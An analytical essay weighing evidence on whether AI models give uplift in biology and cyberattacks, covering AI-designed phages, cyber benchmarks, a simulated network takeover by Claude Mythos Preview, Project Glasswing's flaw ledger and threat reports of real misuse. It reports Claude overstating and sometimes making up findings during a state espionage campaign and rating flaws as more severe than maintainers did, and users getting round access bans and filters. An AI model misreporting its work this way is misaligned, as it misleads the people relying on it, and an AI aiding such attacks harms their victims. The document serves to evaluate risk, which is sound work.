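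Unlike the 2022 chemistry paper, this study made and tested what the software proposed, so it is much stronger evidence that the designs work. It also compared the designed phages with natural ones and found that some of the designed phages were better at a particular job. But showing uplift would require comparing similar researchers designing phages with and without the models. If a second team had built 285 designs by older methods and none had worked, the success rate of those methods would probably have been about 1% or less, and AI's contribution would have been clear.

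Earlier attempts provide a rough comparison. *AI-designed viruses created for the first time*, by Testbiotech, a German institute that assesses the risks of genetic engineering, says that previous efforts to create newly designed phages had been largely unsuccessful. This makes it likely that the models helped, although other techniques have also improved. The article also notes that experts guided the AI, so any uplift was to specialists with a well-equipped laboratory. The study provides no evidence about novices.

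Building and testing also remained difficult. CAS considers these steps a bigger obstacle than computing to developing phage treatments, because the number of designs researchers must build and screen rises steeply as genomes get longer.

### How new the phages were

Scientific American wrote that scientists had used AI "to generate new viruses" and that the advance "may pose immense danger to human health". CAS wrote that the models had composed the genomes "from scratch". On 3 December 2026, a blogger with an academic background in phages challenged the claim of novelty.

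eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, answers "not really" and explains why with an analogy. Imagine training a language model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, then giving it the opening line and asking for a long poem about a man who kills an albatross. If it produces much the same story in slightly different words, it has shown that it knows that poem, not that it can write poetry. In the same way, eukaryote argues, the Evo models produced variations on a phage they already knew.

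The researchers describe their work as the first generative design of complete phage genomes, and they can point to the designs that outcompeted the natural phage and the mixture that overcame bacterial resistance. Plenty of Room's newsletter article *Is the age of generative biology here?* offers them some support, saying that many of the genomes would count as highly novel, and as new species by some standards, even though their template is obvious.

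The two sides use different tests of novelty. If a virus is new when its genome differs enough from any known one, or when it does something useful that its natural relatives cannot, the researchers have a good claim. If it is new only when the model could have designed it without a close natural example, eukaryote has the better case. Plenty of Room reports that designs closer to the natural phage were more likely to work, which suggests that the models did best when they stayed near what they had learned. It is therefore misleading to say that the models designed the viruses "from scratch", but the viruses were not just copies either, because a copy of the natural phage would not have overcome the resistance.

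The dispute matters for forecasts because a model that can vary a known virus may be far from able to design one unlike anything in nature, and success at the first task does not show how soon models will manage the second. Doni Bloomfield, a biosecurity specialist at Fordham University School of Law, told Scientific American that future models might, with more training, suggest entirely new viral or bacterial sequences, and that AI agents might coach non-experts through biological design. Both predictions are about other systems, and the phage study did not test them.

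The precautions that specialists have proposed do not depend on the phage study having measured uplift. Bloomfield urges great caution about extending the work to viruses that infect more complex life. In a commentary published alongside the study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University call for a law requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic genetic material, in place of today's voluntary safeguards. Even eukaryote, who thinks the achievement has been oversold, wants this line of research to stop. Screening would guard against dangerous orders whether the customer got the idea from an AI model, a colleague or a published paper.

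## Cyber claims: tests, simulated networks and counts of real flaws

Building and testing a design is slow in biology, but in software a model can often do both itself within minutes. It can read a program's code, look for a vulnerability (a flaw an attacker could use), write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and run it. A computer can usually check the result, because the exploit either reaches a protected file or doesn't. Researchers can therefore repeat realistic attacks many times on their own machines, without a panel of graders or danger to the public.

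Most cyber studies, however, test the model without human users, so they measure its ability rather than uplift. The two are closer than in biology, because a model that carries out an attack by itself gives much the same help to whoever starts it. They still differ, because someone has to choose a target and set the model up, and a professional may already have tools that do the same job.

### A 2024 trial with novices and experts

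Meta did test people when it released its open-weight model Llama 3 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a trial with 62 volunteers from the company, 31 classed as experts and 31 as novices based on their experience of offensive security (attacking systems to test them). Each volunteer attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with the internet and the model. Neither group did significantly better with the model.

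Everyone worked without the model first, so the trial cannot separate the model's effect from practice, which would raise the second score, or tiredness, which would lower it. Starting half the volunteers with the model would have solved this. With 31 people in a group, the trial could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, at least about half the typical spread in how much people's results changed between the two challenges.

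The trial's result is out of date and is not evidence about the models of 2026. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks on their own, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, so they could give people little help.

### What the automated tests measure

| Type of test | What the model has to do | What the test leaves out |
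|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text | Combining skills over a long attack |
| Exploit building | Turn a described flaw in real software into a working exploit | Finding the flaw |
| Simulated network, or cyber range | Carry out a long chain of steps across several computers | Usually, defenders who respond |
| Search of real code | Find flaws that nobody has reported | Whether an attacker could or would use them |

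Machine grading removes disagreement between graders, but the scores still need interpreting. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used an exploit-building benchmark with 898 real flaws. The benchmark's developers think only 60–70% of these can be exploited in the way the test requires. On that estimate, a model that scores 50% has done about three-quarters of what is possible, and has far less room to improve than a reader who took 100% as the ceiling would think.

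The label on a test can mislead too. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that models found under 20% of the flaws in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. But as Epoch AI explains, CyberGym gives the model a description of each flaw and asks it to make the program crash. That is a real skill, but it is closer to exploiting a flaw than to finding one.

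### Anthropic's claim about Claude Mythos

The distinction between finding and exploiting flaws matters in the biggest argument about AI and hacking so far. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said "demonstrates a leap" in both skills. The company did not release the model generally, but gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in credits, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic also searched open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and said it had already found thousands of serious flaws.

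"A leap" leaves out most of what a complete claim needs. It implies a baseline of earlier models but doesn't specify a fixed budget or who would be able to do what. Sceptics soon disputed different parts of it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called it "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored about as well and that no catastrophe followed. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, wondered whether it was all an overhyped marketing campaign.

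### The simulated network attack

The result that both sides quote most comes from AISI's test. The institute built a simulated company network of about 20 computers, on which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average.

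AISI then tested GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview on the same network.

| Model | Full attacks completed | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later reported as 3 of 10 | about 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not given |

The sceptics' case rested on the second and third rows. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6% on AISI's hardest capture-the-flag tasks. AISI's own post in April had given Mythos 73%, so which model ranks higher depends on which Mythos figure one uses.

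Ten attempts are too few to rank models this close together. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even Mythos's 6 successes against 3 are weak evidence that it is the better model, because two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large in its favour nearly one time in five. The test does provide convincing evidence of a change in April, because two models from different companies completed an attack that every earlier model had failed to finish.

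The network was also an easy target because the model began with access, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The finding is worrying because many organisations are weakly defended, but it is much narrower than the claim that "AI can take over a corporate network".

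The results may understate the model's ability. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap. An attacker with more money could let it continue. The early version also failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers in that network, so the failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. According to AISI, the newer version completed this second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

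### Exploits: about seven months ahead of trend

In June 2026, Epoch AI collected all the public evidence it could find and combined the results of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into a single index. It then fitted a trend line to the scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this good at writing exploits would have arrived around November 2026.

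GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The two intervals overlap, so the index leaves the size of the gap between the models somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI still concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at exploits, and gave two explanations for why others had seen no difference.

- Some of the early comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview, which really was very close to GPT-5.5. The organisations in Project Glasswing received the stronger version.
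- On several older benchmarks, both models were near the highest achievable score. Newer and harder tests separated them.

These are good answers. The first also means that AISI's "3 of 10", still the most familiar number in the dispute, applies to a version that Glasswing's partners never used. The index still has one weakness, because some of the biggest jumps came from a handful of tests, including one that Anthropic designed and ran.

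Another objection is that human experts still directed the work. AISI's staff told Mythos Preview what to attack and connected it to the network. Glasswing's partners are mostly large companies with security teams, and Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce and write up the flaws its models report. On this view, the results show what skilled people can achieve with a new tool but are little evidence of what amateurs could achieve with it.

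The objection is stronger for the search programme than for the simulated attack, where the model planned and carried out the steps by itself once AISI had set the goal. Even in Glasswing, much of the experts' work goes into sparing software maintainers from false alarms, which an attacker has no reason to do. An attacker needs only one working exploit and can check it by trying it. It is still unclear how much skill a person needs to set the model up, choose a realistic target and recover when the model gets stuck. Repeated tests of a model alone cannot settle this, but a study with Meta's design could if it used a current model and assigned volunteers at random.

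### Finding flaws: more ability or more spending?

Schneier's complaint was about finding flaws, and Epoch AI partly agreed with the sceptics on this point. Leading models had already saturated every benchmark it found for this skill, so it turned to records of serious flaws in the products of 21 notable organisations. The number of these flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

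The rise coincided with both the release of Mythos Preview and a very large increase in spending. Suppose a model finds one serious flaw for every $2,000 of computing. A company that spends $20,000 a month finds ten. If it raises its budget to $72,000 and keeps the same model, it finds 36, an increase of 260% with no improvement in the AI. Real searches become harder as the easy flaws run out, so the count would not rise in exact proportion to spending. Still, the number of flaws found depends on both the model's ability and how hard people look, and Project Glasswing changed both. To separate the two effects, someone would have to give an old and a new model the same code and the same budget.

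Anthropic has a private test that comes close. In it, Mythos Preview made programs crash in 76.7% of cases, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. That suggests a solid but not dramatic advance, though the test doesn't separate finding flaws from exploiting them.

There is also evidence that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because recognising a flaw someone has already picked out is easier than discovering it in millions of lines of code. The experience of the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is better evidence. They had already run several AI scanners over their code when they received five findings from Mythos Preview, only one of which was a real vulnerability, and it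 was minor. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, saw no evidence that the model found problems the earlier tools would have missed. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so a model could be much better than earlier tools at finding flaws in ordinary software and still find almost nothing in curl.

Glasswing's partners were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers but noted that it found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's security testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI cautions that these companies received free credits from Anthropic and are not neutral. Cloudflare, another partner, and curl's maintainers both noted that the model raised few false alarms, although only one of its five findings in curl was a real vulnerability.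 Epoch AI thinks false alarms were rare partly because the model could check that a flaw was real by exploiting it.

Epoch AI therefore thinks the improvement in finding flaws was mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. That would save experts a great deal of time, but it would not show that the model finds flaws nobody else can.

### Reported, confirmed, fixed and exploited

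Counts of real flaws look like the most concrete evidence in the field. Most of them use CVE records, which are public entries for individual known vulnerabilities. VulnCheck counted 100,222 new records in 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker had 97,664 a day later. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to searches with AI.

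Almost all of these flaws were in the software before anyone found them. A higher count means people are looking harder, and maintainers can fix the flaws they learn about. The same number could be good or bad news depending on who finds the flaws first. After a wave of critical disclosures in October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that overstretched security teams seemed like "the system working".

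Attackers use very few of the flaws that researchers publish. Microsoft's monthly release for October 2026 covered 1,415 vulnerabilities, and attackers were known to have exploited one of them. VulnCheck puts the exploited share of all CVEs at about 1.4% and says it has stayed stable. Even at a stable share, the number of exploited flaws doubles if the total doubles.

Other sources find a smaller increase. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports an analysis by Cisco's security researchers, who found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks rose 37%. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, which makes the monthly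 rate about two-thirds higher. The three organisations define and detect exploitation differently, and some flaws published this autumn will be exploited later. All three find growth, but none can tell from these totals how much of it came from attackers using AI.

### Anthropic's public ledger

Project Glasswing is the best place to see how much depends on which flaws one counts. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software, with a ledger of individual entries. These were the totals on 2 November 2026:

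| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed, with the fix released | 629 |

Maintainers received 3,225 of the reported findings without an independent check, so the reported findings are not simply a subset of the checked ones. Outside firms have reviewed only about 17% of what Anthropic itself calls candidates, so "38,000 vulnerabilities" would be a serious overstatement.

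Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) is the harshest review of these figures. It reports that only 217 findings were marked as fixed, and that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes. It also traces 442 CVE records to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and reports that attackers had exploited two of the 442.

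Some of this criticism depends on a narrow reading of the data. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked the criticism against the dashboard and found that 217 is the number of ledger entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix. The choice of count affects the trend even more than the total. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reported 421 fixes on the dashboard. By that measure, maintainers had fixed 208 more flaws by November, so the repair work had not stalled.

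Glasswing's "fix rate" also depends on which total the fixes are divided by. The 629 fixes are 12% of the findings reported to maintainers but 1.7% of all candidates, and VulnCheck's 217 are 0.6% of all candidates. The 12% is the fairest measure of how maintainers have responded, because they cannot fix a flaw that nobody has told them about.

The figure is still low. Anthropic had already reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, according to a post on the Openwall (2026) security mailing list. Even if all 629 fixes were for those flaws, around 60% of the flaws would still have had no known fix more than five months later. The true share may be a little lower, because Anthropic has since removed some duplicates from its totals. Anthropic's defenders said in May that it was too early to judge, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. That was reasonable then, but the 90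 days have since passed for all of these flaws.

VulnCheck also questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real. The figure is accurate for the 6,376 findings that outside firms examined, but it includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that a maintainer will probably never fix. Maintainers apply a stricter test. By November, Stenberg had assessed 25 of a later batch of Anthropic's reports on curl, and he judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were low-severity. Again, curl is an unusually hard case, but maintainers have to read every report they receive, so a high rate of confirmed bugs doesn't help them much if most of those bugs don't matter to them.

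Claude also rated flaws as more severe than their maintainers did. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. Garrity compared the ratings in September, when few findings had both. If the pattern holds more widely, the count in a claim of "thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities" based on the model's own ratings would fall by almost half under maintainers' ratings.

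Most of the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger may reflect Anthropic's record-keeping more than competition from other researchers. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many of the reported findings it reclassified were duplicates of its own other findings. Garrity treats the duplicates as a sign that other researchers were finding the same flaws while Anthropic waited to report them. That does happen, and Garrity counted 18 findings whose fixes came before Anthropic's report. VulnCheck had also earlier described a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that AISLE found and helped to fix well before Anthropic reported it. These cases matter because a flaw that someone else would have found anyway is not evidence of uplift.

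VulnCheck's figure of two exploited flaws out of 442 is weak evidence for Garrity's claim that the danger was exaggerated. Defenders found these flaws with a restricted model and reported them privately, often with a fix ready before the details came out. Attackers would probably use few of them even if the model were extremely dangerous. Glasswing was meant to keep exploitation low, so a low figure does not show what attackers could do with the same model.

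The 442 records also leave out most of the flaws that Glasswing's corporate partners found and quietly fixed in their own products, so they understate the programme's results by an unknown amount. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and promotes its products in its posts, so it has a reason to present official sources as unreliable. KIberblick, which corrected some of its figures, also runs a scanning service. It checks every finding before reporting it, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has sent them. That suggests Glasswing's low fix rate depends more on the number of reports and how carefully people filter them than on the quality of the model.

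Both sides agree that people are now the bottleneck. Anthropic said in October that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. A model that finds twice as many flaws may therefore give defenders little extra protection until someone can check and fix them, while attackers don't have to work through the same backlog.

### Free models and the moving baseline

How much Mythos Preview could add for attackers also depends on what they could download for free, and that changed quickly during 2026.

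In July, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was still well behind the best closed models. AISI found that it got about as far through the 32-step attack as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. In June, Uren (2026) had argued in a Lawfare newsletter that open models made the Mythos debate "moot". That was premature, because no open model had yet been shown to do what Mythos Preview could.

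By autumn the argument was stronger. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry bases Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag on a newer GLM model, GLM-5.3. Six to seven months before the estimate's date of 16 October is mid-March to mid-April, and Mythos Preview appeared within that range, on 7 April.

A lag measured in months does not show that free models had caught up with Mythos. It summarizes the gap well when abilities rise smoothly, but Epoch AI's own review found a sudden jump in April, so a free model that matches the best closed model of late March could be well short of the best one two weeks later. AISI similarly warned in July that its measured gap did not predict whether open models would reproduce the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Finding out requires running the same tests on the open and closed models.

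Claims about how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking should also rest on measures of hacking ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model, 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. That figure is for general ability, so it does not show that open-weight models are three months behind at hacking.

The baseline also includes price. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, though V4-Pro got less far. When attempts are that cheap, an attacker can afford many failures, so a success rate that looks low over ten attempts may be good enough.

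The value of Mythos Preview's restricted release to defenders depends on how many flaws they repaired before free models could exploit them. The number of released fixes only partly measures this, because a fix protects nobody until people install it. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but the updates containing them had not yet reached users.

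## Reports of real misuse

Tests and trials use volunteers or models in place of real attackers. AI companies can also observe real attackers, because people who misuse a chatbot leave a record of what they asked it to do. Some developers now publish threat reports that describe accounts they have banned and what the users were trying to do.

Threat reports describe people with real motives and targets, such as a criminal who picked an airline as a victim and risked arrest to steal its passenger records. No trial can reproduce this, because volunteers in a planning study, for example, don't want to hurt anyone. Reports can also reveal uses that no tester had thought to test.

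Reports of real misuse lack a baseline for judging uplift, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without the model. A professional criminal might have used other software, hired help or downloaded a free model. The published cases are also unrepresentative. A developer sees only the people who use its own products, detects only some of those who misuse them, and publishes only some of what it detects. The reports mostly miss careful attackers and those who run open-weight models on their own computers.

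### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-known case became public on 13 November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The company said the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work independently, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

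Anthropic inferred that share from the speed, number and pattern of the requests. At peak times the model carried out several operations per second, which is good evidence that software, not a person typing, was driving the attack. It is weaker evidence for a percentage, because Anthropic doesn't say what it counted as a unit of work. In one of its two examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. If the shorter times in each example are paired, and likewise the longer ones, people accounted for about 3–5% of the working time, less than the 10–20% of effort that Anthropic attributes to them overall.

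The percentage also excludes preparation. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that people built the system that directed Claude and that this was the hardest part. People also had to check the results, because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up.

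Even an exact figure for automation would not measure uplift. Attackers have long used ordinary software to automate parts of their work, so an older tool might have done some of what Claude did. Klein's estimate that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people is more useful, because it compares the work with and without the model. But it is Anthropic's own judgement, and it is about saving labour. The estimate does not support Anthropic's suggestion that less experienced groups may now be able to do the same, because the company describes this group as well resourced and professionally coordinated.

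### What critics could not check

Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the computers it came from. Other organisations can search their own records for these traces. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without them, defenders could not tell whether they had been victims of the same campaign. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that Anthropic's report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing products could detect the techniques it described.

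Other critics doubted Anthropic's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who accused the company of using "dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence. Meta had released open-weight models, so both companies had a commercial interest in the argument, but those interests don't show whether Anthropic's account was accurate. The Stack's comparison with the security firm Volexity is more useful. A month earlier, Volexity had reported that a group it believed to be linked to China was probably using language models, and it had published indicators.

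Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. This partly answers the complaint, since some defenders could act on the information, though everyone else still had to take the company's word. Anthropic has since moved towards its critics' position by including indicators for many of the cases in its September 2026 threat report.

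Indicators can help confirm that an attack took place and who was behind it, but they would not have settled the argument about automation, because the evidence for "80–90%" is in Anthropic's own logs. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), asked for more relevant details, including which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, how often people had to step in, and how reliable the output was. An independent reviewer with access to the logs could answer those questions without publishing anything useful to attackers.

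Members of Congress acted on Anthropic's account without waiting for confirmation. Within two weeks, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) repeated it in a letter asking the company to testify. US senators Hassan and Ernst also relied on it in a letter asking a federal office for answers by 9 January 2026. Asking questions is a reasonable response to an unverified report. The committee was also more precise than some journalists. It wrote of "intrusion attempts" against about 30 targets, whereas CyberScoop's article, though sceptical in other ways, said the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations.

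Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found it odd for a Chinese state group to use a closely monitored American product when it could have built something in-house. She wondered whether the group wanted to be seen. That is speculation, but her point about in-house systems matters because a group that built one would not appear in Anthropic's data.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

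A single case cannot show a trend, but Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

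The researchers chose these accounts because they had enough detail about each one to classify what the person had done, so the accounts are not a random sample of attackers, or even of banned accounts. The researchers also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Better detection could in principle explain the whole increase. Suppose that 1,500 people misuse a model in each half of the year, of whom 1,000 are low risk and 500 are medium risk or higher. In the first half, the company catches a fifth of each group, or 200 low-risk accounts and 100 riskier ones, so 33% of the accounts it catches are riskier. In the second half, it still catches a fifth of the low-risk group but now catches half of the riskier group, or 250 accounts. The riskier share rises to 56%, even though the attackers have not changed.

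Guru and colleagues offer some evidence that attackers changed their behavior. In the second half, people asked for more help with work inside networks they had already entered and less help with preparation. However, a company would see the same pattern if it had become better at spotting requests for help inside networks.

The study also states that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a change in the share of risky accounts cannot show that. To show growth, Anthropic would need to look equally hard for attackers over time and count people instead of accounts. In one case the company described later, two linked Iranian units were using 16 accounts.

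The shares are more useful for describing what detected offenders wanted from AI. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used AI to develop malicious software, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network after breaking in. These figures help a developer decide which requests its filters should look for. They leave out every hacker who did not use Claude or did not get caught, so they do not show what share of all hackers write malicious software with AI. They also do not show how many attacks worked, and Guru and colleagues say their scores do not predict success.

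The researchers also conclude that the people who gain most from AI are not necessarily the most skilled. They base this on a weak correlation (0.28) between an account holder's technical skill and the rest of the risk score. But that score reflects how concerning a case is, not how much the model improved someone's performance. The most skilled attackers may also be the best at avoiding detection, in which case the sample would miss many of the people who matter most to the comparison.

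### Uplift in the September 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", and considers the speed, scale and depth of each operation. This is the right comparison, but Anthropic can observe only what happened with AI. It relies on its analysts' judgement of what would have happened without AI, and expresses that judgement in words. Anthropic rates influence campaigns on a published six-category scale of how far their content spread, which lets readers compare them, but it has no such scale for uplift in its cyber cases.

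Anthropic says the published cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. They are therefore good evidence of what some people have managed to do, but not of how often such misuse happens.

The strongest cyber case involves a Russian-speaking group whose targets included Ukrainian and other European government bodies. Anthropic found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations, stolen hundreds of gigabytes of data, and used AI at every stage of the operation. Outsiders can check more of this case than they could in 2025. The attribution is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian espionage group, and Microsoft had published its own account of one of the group's methods in July.

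This makes it likely that the attacks happened much as Anthropic describes. But the outside evidence covers only the attacks, and the account of what AI contributed still comes from Anthropic. If the attribution is right, the attackers' baseline without AI is also high, because Midnight Blizzard was breaking into government systems years before Claude existed. Anthropic's most worrying conclusion is that capable attackers can now adapt faster than defenders can detect them, but it qualifies this with "at least in theory".

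A case involving a less powerful attacker may be more informative about uplift. One French-speaking activist, working alone, broke into at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics. Anthropic says that campaigns on this scale would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier. That is plausible, since AISI had shown that models could carry out long attacks on a simulated network by themselves. But lone hackers also broke into large organisations before AI. Estimating the uplift would require knowing what this person could do before, or how similar activists fared without a model.

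Anthropic says that none of the cyber operations depended on an entirely new technique. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* sums this up as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Cheaper attacks can still cause much more harm in total, because criminals can go after victims who were previously not worth the effort.

The report cannot show how much the strongest models would help attackers. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and every cyber case involved less capable ones. Attackers may have lacked access to the stronger models, the safeguards on those models may have worked, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

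### Five biology cases

The same report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic believes that no private company had published evidence of this kind before. It withholds their names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

| Research | Claude's part | Possible benefit | Reason for concern |
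|---|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | Filters blocked a grant application, but Claude later edited research documents | Better vaccines and treatments | The work could make the virus more harmful, and a military institute was due to carry it out |
| An animal virus with pandemic potential | Older, weaker models helped with planning, analysis and writing for several weeks | Earlier warning of dangerous natural strains | The findings could help someone create such a strain |
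| A different family of viruses | Claude drafted a full grant application in about an hour | Understanding how to weaken a virus | The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen its harmful effects |
| Animal venoms | Claude helped build a catalogue of toxins and a system for designing new ones | New painkillers and antidepressants | Some of the toxins could incapacitate people |
| Other toxins | Claude helped redesign them and write progress reports | Mainly medical aims | The researcher asked for deliberately vague descriptions |

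All the users had also got round Anthropic's ban on access from certain countries. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, thinks this could be a sign of secrecy or simply of scientists wanting the best tools for their careers. In *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), Koblentz says that nobody can determine from these cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. He notes that the viruses already threaten public health and that the US military also funds research on infectious diseases. Another expert, whom Gounder does not name, thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as colleagues in America and Europe.

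Two former US officials who saw the report before publication were more alarmed. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw them as real-world support for fears that bad actors were covertly using AI to develop dangerous pathogens.

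Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better. Weber treats the purpose of the research as established, but Anthropic says it could not determine that purpose. Koblentz would want to examine the scientists' publications, funding, institutions and any other signs of a weapons programme, but outsiders cannot do this without names. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the names, since identifying scientists who may be innocent could put them at risk, so only the company and any authorities it has informed can investigate further.

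Whether a user intends harm is also a separate question from whether the model provides uplift. Anthropic does estimate uplift in the animal virus case, and judges that the help was limited and mainly clerical. Writing the grant application in an hour may have saved someone weeks, but scientists routinely write such applications without AI, and an application is only an early step towards a result. Anthropic presents the five cases as evidence that researchers linked to hostile states want to use its models and regularly get round its controls. It says the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats that Claude is making worse.

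Some of these distinctions disappeared in the news coverage:

- The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic does not assert.
- Volz's headline said that Anthropic had "blocked" the efforts. Its filters did block the grant application in the first case. In the other four, Claude provided help and Anthropic banned the accounts afterwards.
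- Anthropic had also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. For CNN, McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, described all 35 or so as involving "potentially concerning activity".

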